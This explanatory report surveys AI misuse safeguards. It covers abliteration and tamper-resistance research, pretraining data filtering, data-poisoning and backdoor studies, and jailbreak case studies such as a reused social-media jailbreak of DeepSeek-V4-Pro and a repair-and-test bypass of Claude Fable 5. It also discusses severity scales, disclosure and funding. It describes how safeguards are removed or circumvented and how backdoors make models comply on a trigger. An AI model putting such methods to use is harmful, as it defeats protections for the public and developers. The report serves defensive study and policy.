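"Abliteration", a form of tampering that needs no fine-tuning, removes a model's capacity to refuse. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, describes the process as uncertain for the largest models and says it often makes them perform worse. A tampering test should therefore measure both whether the altered model complies and how capable it still is.

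### Making safeguards hard to remove

Some researchers try to make models resistant to tampering. A developer can simulate fine-tuning attacks during training and adjust the parameters so that the attacks achieve little. Other methods, including circuit breakers, are meant to suppress dangerous knowledge the model has already learned.

Designers often report that these defences withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues find that the best hold out for only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Most defences also train against a narrow range of attacks, so an attacker can pick a different one.

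*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that several of these defences leave the harmful knowledge in place, where attacks simpler than fine-tuning can still reach it. Adding abliteration to the attacks used in training, as the paper proposes, made both abliteration and fine-tuning less successful. Such results are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by running the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models.

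### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The other main approach is to keep dangerous material out of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so that attackers have nothing to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at AISI and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in how the researchers filtered the text and which safeguards, if any, they added afterwards.

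The full filter had two stages. The first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier then selected which of those to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

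To avoid working with dangerous information, the researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

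On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on other subjects did not fall. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected only by later training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

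The 10,000-step attack still took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training data would be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They did not measure how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

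Filtering also fails if the attacker supplies the missing information. When the researchers gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. An attacker who already has the right passage may need little help from a model, although a model could still help a novice understand it.

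The models were also weaker than others of their size and were not trained as chat assistants, so the experiment provides little evidence about an agent that can search for papers and plan laboratory work.

### Where filtering works and where it doesn't

Results since then have been mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove, but a model doesn't need precise facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request.

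Filtering might work better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering out a subject reduced performance on it more as models grew. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model has.

Other researchers want to keep more of the harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens, because unwanted material often appears inside otherwise useful documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) addresses dangerous text that the filter misses. It describes methods that confine dangerous knowledge to particular parameters during training, so that the developer can delete those parameters afterwards. One such method still worked when the developer had identified only half of the harmful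 examples.

Computer security is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept its general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (FAR.AI, November 2026) reported that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when testers used a short, reusable piece of text. The model's refusals are therefore weak, but these rates don't show whether removing the data worked, because a model can agree to help and then do the job badly.

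### The DeepSeek-V4-Pro test

In May 2026, FAR.AI had found much the same weakness in a model from another Chinese company. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. Three attacks that need little skill then succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain.

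The easiest attack used, unchanged, a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. It took about 15 minutes and worked on every request. The other two attacks took about 45 and 150 minutes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

The researchers ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, so the attacks did not depend on the weights being public. The company could have filtered requests and replies there, or blocked a jailbreak that was already circulating. For its later leaderboard, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so weak safeguards are not limited to open-weight developers.

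DeepSeek can repair its online service and train a better version, but because the weights are open, the jailbreak will keep working on copies of the old one. Better refusals would not have solved this either, because someone with a copy could train them away. A closed model with equally poor safeguards would be just as easy to break at first, but its developer could fix it after release.

DeepSeek later paid for an outside evaluation of an updated version. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026) reports that the evaluation found gains, but also that people can bypass the model's safeguards.

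### How few documents can poison a model

An open-weight model often passes through several groups that modify and reshare it, and any of them could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. An attacker can also poison a model, open or closed, by planting text on web pages that its developer collects for training.

In October 2025, researchers at AISI, Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute challenged researchers' earlier assumption that such an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If that were true, large models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training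 data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed the same percentage for both, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. The result shows that a small, roughly fixed number of documents can plant a behaviour that ordinary tests would miss, since the models wrote normally without the trigger. Teaching an agent to steal files may take more than 250 documents. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that follows pretraining. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor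 that made a model switch from English to German.

Another of their experiments was closer to real misuse. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but included examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. In practice, an attacker would have to get poisoned examples into a developer's fine-tuning data, perhaps by working for a contractor. Researchers know less about how feasible that is than about how feasible it is to plant text on the web.

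### Tracing, detecting and limiting poison

Defenders have one advantage against data poisoning that they lack against jailbreaks. A poisoner has to choose the documents before the developer inspects the data and tests the model, while someone planning a jailbreak can study the finished defence first.

The developer can try to trace a suspicious behaviour to its source. Influence functions, for example, estimate how a model would change if a particular training example were missing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests using this tracing to find the examples behind risky capabilities and build safer datasets. Good records also help. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a research programme of the American defence department, includes work on verifiable histories of AI systems and their data.

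Researchers can test a tracing method by planting poisoned documents themselves, then counting how many of them it finds and how many clean documents it wrongly flags. They can also retrain the model without the flagged documents to see whether the behaviour the poison caused disappears, but this is expensive for a large model. The test should include poison that a search for the triggering prompt would miss, such as an attack cited by Souly and colleagues that teaches a model how to respond to a particular prompt without the prompt ever appearing in the training data.

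A developer can also search the finished model for triggers instead of examining the data. A fair test of such a search has one team plant a backdoor and another look for it without knowing the trigger, as in a 2024 competition that Souly and colleagues cite. Finding a trigger proves that the model has a backdoor, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it has none, because almost any phrase could be a trigger.

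A third kind of defence limits how much any small set of documents can affect the result. Suppose a developer uses a fixed rule to divide the training documents into separate groups, trains one model on each group and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned document can then corrupt only one model. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, m poisoned documents cannot change the result as long as:

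*m < (n₁ − n₂) ÷ 2*

The lead is divided by two because a corrupted model can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winner needs a lead of more than 500 votes, so the developer would have to train more than 500 models even if they all agreed. This may be affordable for a small classifier, but not for a leading language model, and each model would learn from less than 0.2% of the data. The guarantee comes from a proof, so testers don't need to simulate every attack. They measure how many answers have a large enough lead, and how much accuracy the system loses by dividing its data.

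### The argument over open release

Critics of open release point out that a published model cannot be withdrawn if it turns out to be dangerous. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind the leading models, and warns that their growing hacking capabilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

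That gap may make open models look safer than they are. NIST notes that testers switched off the safeguards on closed American models when comparing their hacking ability with Kimi K3's. An ordinary attacker would face those safeguards, but could remove any that came with Kimi K3.

Supporters of open weights reply that outsiders can't build good defences for models they can't examine. Much of the research on defences depends on open weights, including work on circuit breakers, Meta SecAlign and whether reasoning affects refusals. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the most advanced. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

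Defence research doesn't always need the most capable model. O'Brien and colleagues published their models for others to study, and judged this safe partly because more capable open models already existed. They did not release the dangerous text they had filtered out. But a defence that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so some researchers will also need access to leading systems.

A developer can provide some of that access before a release it can't undo, for example by letting a small group test the model or keeping part of the model on its own servers. It can also fine-tune the model as an attacker would and publish the results. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported doing this before release.

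## Judging how serious a jailbreak is

A developer who learns of a new jailbreak has to decide whether to fix it next month or tonight, or take the model offline. The attack success rate and the cost to jailbreak aren't enough to decide this, because they don't measure how much harm the jailbreak enables. Suppose two jailbreaks each cost $50 to find and work every time. One gets a model to explain how a computer virus from 2003 spread, which textbooks already cover. The other is more urgent because it gets the model to find unknown flaws in hospital software.

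A jailbreak's severity is how much harm it makes possible. This depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many harmful tasks it works on, and how easily other people can find and use it. Experts can agree on what a jailbreak did and still disagree about its severity. In June 2026, one of the most capable public models went offline for almost three weeks because of such a disagreement.

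### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the extra safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. Anyone who completely bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have had the same abilities.

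Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their report, describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it, and the researchers used its output to write scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

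According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials about the report on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply and received no details of the threat.

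The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

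Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official who said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA) did not think the first changes were good enough. Anthropic then made more changes. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

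It came back with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's count, blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this increase when it announced the change, so outsiders couldn't judge how much useful work the change had disrupted. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, and an adaptive attacker would try variations.

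### Three views of the bypass

Fortune (2026) reports that administration officials told Anthropic the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. One official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none exceeded Mythos's level. A gap in a filter is more worrying if the model behind it is more dangerous, even if nobody has yet used the gap for anything serious.

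The news site Semafor also reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Anthropic considered the bypass narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, the company said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known flaws. It later found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit.

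Anthropic said its classifiers have a safety margin that covers many probably harmless requests, and that this margin was wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifiers and still produce nothing dangerous. Anthropic said Amazon's technique was a jailbreak of this kind and that no tester had found a universal one. It also objected that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release a model.

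Moussouris went further and said the behaviour was not a bypass at all. Defenders routinely ask a model to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair. She argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. She had seen something similar in 2013, when an international agreement on "intrusion software" was worded so broadly that it accidentally put ordinary security work under export controls. Anthropic had asked for her opinion, but she told The Atlantic that it wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

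Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They accepted that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but said others could too.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the best evidence that the bypass was minor, because it addresses what the jailbreak added beyond what those models could already do. But it covers only the examples in Amazon's report. On harder code, the same technique might have helped Fable 5 find flaws that weaker models miss. Kahn points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the process too. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but Axios reported no results.

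The exploit is also hard to describe as routine defensive work. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which includes exploit development as a high-risk activity with both defensive and criminal uses. Anthropic lists repairing simple or known flaws as harmless. By these standards, most of what Amazon's researchers got was harmless or nearly so, but one result was of a kind Anthropic wanted to prevent.

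Moussouris was partly right about the repair. Anthropic blocked the technique, but only by blocking more of the harmless work she wanted to protect. CAISI's opinion is less clear. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, while the official quoted by Axios said CAISI had found the first changes inadequate. Both accounts could be true, since a filter can be strong overall and still miss one technique.

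### Anthropic's four-part scale

Developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to step in. In its redeployment note, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools. The score is low if a weaker public model could do the same and high if the jailbreak would significantly speed up an expert.
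- **Breadth of capability gain** is the number of different offensive tasks on which the same technique works.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. A technique that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low, and one that works on the first or second try scores high.
- **Discoverability** is how easily someone could obtain the technique. The score is low if this takes specialist knowledge and high if the technique is already online.

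Anthropic published a fuller draft soon afterwards, covering only computer security. An assessor adds the four scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor can then raise the level, but not lower it, for reasons such as a single very dangerous output, the lack of any quick fix, or a combination with other known weaknesses.

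Adding scores is reasonable on a scale like this. The total harm from a jailbreak is roughly:

*total harm ≈ harm per successful use × number of successful uses*

Adding the logarithms of two quantities gives the logarithm of their product, so adding the scores follows the formula if each point stands for a fixed multiple of harm or use. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools needs a separate rule, because no number of uses would make it harmful. In Anthropic's draft, a score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0.

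Capability gain can change even if the jailbreak doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before its disclosure would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

### Scoring two invented jailbreaks

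Suppose a jailbreak posted on a popular forum gets a model to write an attack on one known flaw in an old office printer. The jailbreak works on the first try and saves a novice an afternoon of searching. Meanwhile, a small team spends months finding a universal jailbreak that gives expert-level help with almost any kind of cyberattack. The team tells nobody about it, and using it takes skill and many retries.

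The table gives both a score from 0 to 4 on each criterion, with equal weights. These numbers are illustrative, since Anthropic's draft has its own scoring tables.

| Criterion | Public printer jailbreak | Secret universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth of capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 9 |

The totals are equal, but few developers would treat the two jailbreaks as equally urgent. The printer jailbreak can't get much worse, but if the universal one leaked, its discoverability score would immediately rise to 4 and its total to 13. An assessor has the power to raise a level, and would probably be right to use it to rate the universal jailbreak higher from the start.

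In Anthropic's draft, a technique scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted researcher is keeping it confidential. Confidentiality is reassuring when the jailbreak is known only to honest researchers who have told the developer, but it offers no protection against a criminal group that found the jailbreak and means to use it.

### A rival scale and what happened next

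Four days before Anthropic's note, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed another scale in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Its four criteria are universality, depth, unlocks (the dangerous content or abilities that the jailbreak provides) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce it). Depth, which has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's version, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one exchange from one that lasts through a long conversation or a long task by an agent. This distinction is useful because an attacker who wants an agent to carry out a whole operation needs more than one answer. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended the jailbreak to agents' tasks within days.

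CNAS also wants CAISI and the NSA to assess reported jailbreaks. They would reproduce each one, test it on other companies' models and match the government's response to the risk. Responses could range from asking for a fix to cutting off public access, and could include help for the likely targets of an attack. Officials had to improvise in June. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* makes the same criticism and notes that concerns about Fable 5's safeguards reached the government informally.

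An agreed scale would have narrowed the dispute over Fable 5, though not ended it. On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass scored zero or close to it for capability gain. To justify a higher score, the government would have had to show that the technique let Fable 5 do something that weaker models couldn't, which testers could have checked in days. But Anthropic designed its scale during a dispute in which a low score would have helped the company, which is a good reason for someone else to do the scoring.

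Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares Anthropic's proposed scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. Anthropic's scale is far less established. Anthropic still called it an early draft on its page in late November 2026, and no other developer appears to have announced using it.

### GovAI's standard for biological safeguards

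A severity scale rates one jailbreak after somebody has found it. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, wants developers to report in advance how well their safeguards work. In June 2026 it published GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which has seven recommendations:

1. Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with the rate of false refusals.
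2. Report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have.
3. Assess each major way of offering a model separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.
4. State how the safeguards will get stricter as the model becomes more helpful to someone planning biological misuse.
5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards after new findings.
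6. Set up access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more capable in science.
7. Add other forms of oversight wherever those researchers get a less restricted model.

Several of these recommendations would have been useful in June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the kind of pair the third covers. The second covers much the same information as Anthropic's capability gain, but before an incident rather than during one. GovAI also includes false refusals in the standard, while Anthropic's scale rates only the jailbreak and not the drawbacks of blocking it.

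The first recommendation is the easiest to follow, because suitable tests already exist. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that measures whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and answer safe ones. In August 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, set out plans for a working group to make biological evaluations comparable. NTI (2026) proposes treating each result as a description of a particular system, including its tools and safeguards, under a particular test procedure.

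GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and leave out others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine all of them into "safeguard levels" that would show which kinds of attacker a system can withstand. These levels would make the threat model part of the rating, which neither severity scale does explicitly.

### Why jailbreaks are hard to report

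Others can't rate or fix a jailbreak if its discoverer keeps it secret. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers often have no safe way to report one. Both have looked for jailbreaks professionally, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so they know the problem well but have a stake in it.

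They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting weaknesses. Both companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses, in this case ones related to biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and the company then grades the report by criteria the researcher can't see. The NDA has no end date and may prevent the researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

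Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google offers a feedback button instead, but it doesn't let users describe the method or find out what happened to their report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced detailed guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

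Companies may have a legal reason to stay silent about a danger, since a written record of it could help someone sue them later. Researchers face legal risks too, because looking for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use. The response to Amazon's report may have added a political risk. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Nolan that the export controls could discourage AI companies from being open with the government.

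Some people announce jailbreaks publicly instead of reporting them through official channels. SecurityWeek reports that shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have bypassed its safeguards, and posted screenshots. Publishing a working jailbreak pressures the developer to act, but also makes it available to criminals before there is a fix.

### What bug bounties can and can't do

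Bounties give skilled people a reason to report what they find. Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports more than 300,000 chats during the week of the challenge. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a later, standing programme that also looks for universal jailbreaks and checks whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attempts.

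A programme aimed at universal jailbreaks rewards breadth, which is only one part of severity, so a researcher who finds a narrow jailbreak with very dangerous results may earn nothing. Secrecy requirements also put some people off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 but thought the non-disclosure agreement was "a lot to ask".

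Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open, although it doesn't pay. Anyone can submit a report without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, since the government had just shut down Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak. They want the same arrangement for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons.

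### The proposal for a clearinghouse

They suggest that developers start with changes they can make on their own:

- limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful outputs, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period
- allow researchers to inform governments and other affected companies
- publish the criteria for severity, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals
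- keep reporting channels open all year for every serious kind of harm
- share data on jailbreaks and repairs with other developers

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports and grade them by a common standard. It would inform all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, then give the companies a limited time to fix the problem. After that, researchers could publish with credit and receive a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks were found in each model, how severe they were and how long they took to fix.

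Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities took a first step by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same centre. The tool still depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

The plan would deal with the conflict of interest in letting companies grade their own failures. It would also give governments a better source of information than phone calls from a company's competitors or investors. But a clearinghouse would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need very good security.

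### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

A jailbreak may have no single cause, whereas a software flaw usually has a definite one that a programmer can often remove without making the program less useful. Anthropic's new classifier still lets through a small share of attempts that use Amazon's technique, and it interferes with harmless work. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across several disciplines and that disclosure programmes are therefore the wrong approach. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, as in the rapid response experiments. This is a fair reply for similar jailbreaks, but those experiments didn't include an attacker who adapts to the defence.

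It is also harder to agree on whether a jailbreak is a fault. Nobody would say software is working as intended if a stranger can take over a computer by sending a message, but Moussouris said Fable 5 was working as intended. A clearinghouse would need each developer's rules about what its model should refuse, because the same answer might break one company's rules and not another's.

The evidence can be dangerous as well. Someone who finds a software flaw can often demonstrate it harmlessly on their own machine, but to prove that a jailbreak gives real help with a biological weapon, a researcher may have to produce the instructions, and the person who grades the report has to read them. This risk is a good reason for some secrecy and for checking who submits and handles reports, even if current NDAs go too far.

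A repair to a closed model's filters protects every user at once, unlike a software update, which many people put off installing. With open-weight models, waiting for a repair doesn't help people who run old copies, so a clearinghouse would have to decide whether to publish a technique that will always work on those copies.

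## How funders decide what research to prioritise

Independent tests, shared severity scales and new defences cost money, and a company that pays for them gives much of the benefit to its rivals. Governments could pay instead. The argument for public funding has four premises:

1. Exploits harm people who neither sell nor buy the AI system.
2. Companies spend too little on defences that bring them no commercial return.
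3. Research can make systems harder to exploit.
4. Public grants pay for work that would not otherwise happen.

A funder has to check all four for each kind of project, because they hold much better for some kinds than for others.

### Harm to people outside the sale

If a chatbot helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the attack harms patients who had no part in buying the chatbot. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on outsiders and so isn't reflected in the price. These costs could be very large. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely AI was to cause catastrophic harm. Even assuming practical countermeasures, the experts put the likelihood above 10% for several risks, including weapons and cyberattacks.

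Making developers legally liable for the damage, which opponents of grants might propose instead, would reduce the problem but not remove it. Liability would give developers a reason to prevent the damage, but a victim would have to prove which model the attacker used, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. If an attack did $100 billion of damage and the developer was worth $10 billion, the developer would pay at most a tenth of the cost.

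This premise is weaker for prompt injection, because the customer is often the victim. Priya's employer can refuse to buy an assistant that leaks client files, which gives the seller a commercial reason to fix it, although the clients harmed by a leak are still outsiders. The employer has difficulty finding out which assistant is safer, so public money could help more here by paying for tests than for another defence.

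### Do companies really spend too little?

Developers' own investment seems to explain much of the recent progress against jailbreaks. Companies have reasons to spend on safeguards. Anthropic, for example, had to shut off its best public model for almost three weeks over a disputed jailbreak.

Developers spend on defences where their reasons to do so are strongest. FAR.AI found that Grok and Gemini had much better protection in biology than in chemistry or explosives. A developer also gains little from paying for a test that might embarrass it, or from publishing a defence that failed. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) adds that a developer may want to understate what its model can do to meet regulatory standards, and so may put too little into finding hidden abilities.

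The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security experts in 2026 and concluded that the US government can't verify what the leading AI labs say, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The experts also worried that depending on the industry's expertise could lead to regulatory capture, in which regulators serve the companies they oversee. According to CyberScoop, federal agencies have built up their own ability to test AI, but commercial companies still hold much of the access and expertise. The case for publicly funding independent testing is therefore stronger than the case for funding filters on a company's own product.

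The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a white paper from a French nonprofit that runs an annual conference on world affairs, states that for every $400 invested each year in AI capabilities, about $1 goes to philanthropically funded research on AI safety and security. This measure of underinvestment needs care because it doesn't match the paper's note on the calculation, which compares "hundreds of billions of dollars" of investment with about $200 million of philanthropy. At 400 to 1, $200 million of philanthropy would correspond to only $80 billion of investment, while $200 billion of investment would make the ratio 1,000 to 1.

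The ratio also leaves out safety spending by governments and AI companies, so it overstates the imbalance. Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show how much research is needed. If higher chip prices doubled capability spending, the ratio would double, but the need for defences would stay the same.

### Can research make systems harder to exploit?

Researchers have published defences for AI systems for more than a decade, and other researchers have broken most of those they retested. A sceptic could reasonably argue that more grants could just produce more defences that fail.

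Some lines of work have done better. Training image classifiers on images altered to fool them gave partial protection that survived adaptive tests. CaMeL can rule out certain attacks on agents by design, and filtering a small model's training data made dangerous biological knowledge much harder to restore. These successes support funding particular approaches that have passed hard tests, or that would teach researchers something if they failed, rather than all robustness research.

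### Would the work have happened anyway?

A grant may simply replace money that a company or charity would have provided, or move a scarce researcher from one useful project to another. Economists call the work that happens only because of a grant its additionality.

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its research fund had committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months, and the grantees suddenly lost their support. The Paris Peace Forum white paper observes that when a funder in this field withdraws, no other source is ready to take over. This is some evidence that other funders were not eager to pay for the same projects, since more of them would presumably have stepped in if they had been. But the collapse was four years ago, and several funders have since committed more.

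The white paper also cites research that weakens the case for themed funding calls. Such calls change the direction of research only gradually, and about as much as unthemed funding does. New funding also tends to strengthen existing networks of collaborators.

A funder can test whether its grants lead to work that wouldn't otherwise happen by following applicants who narrowly missed a grant. If most of them do the proposed work anyway, the grants add little. The white paper describes a European foundation that draws lots among applications that pass a quality threshold, because reviewers can't reliably rank them. A lottery would also allow a fairer comparison of funded and unfunded applicants, since only chance would determine which applicants in the draw received grants.

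### Missing defences and unused ones

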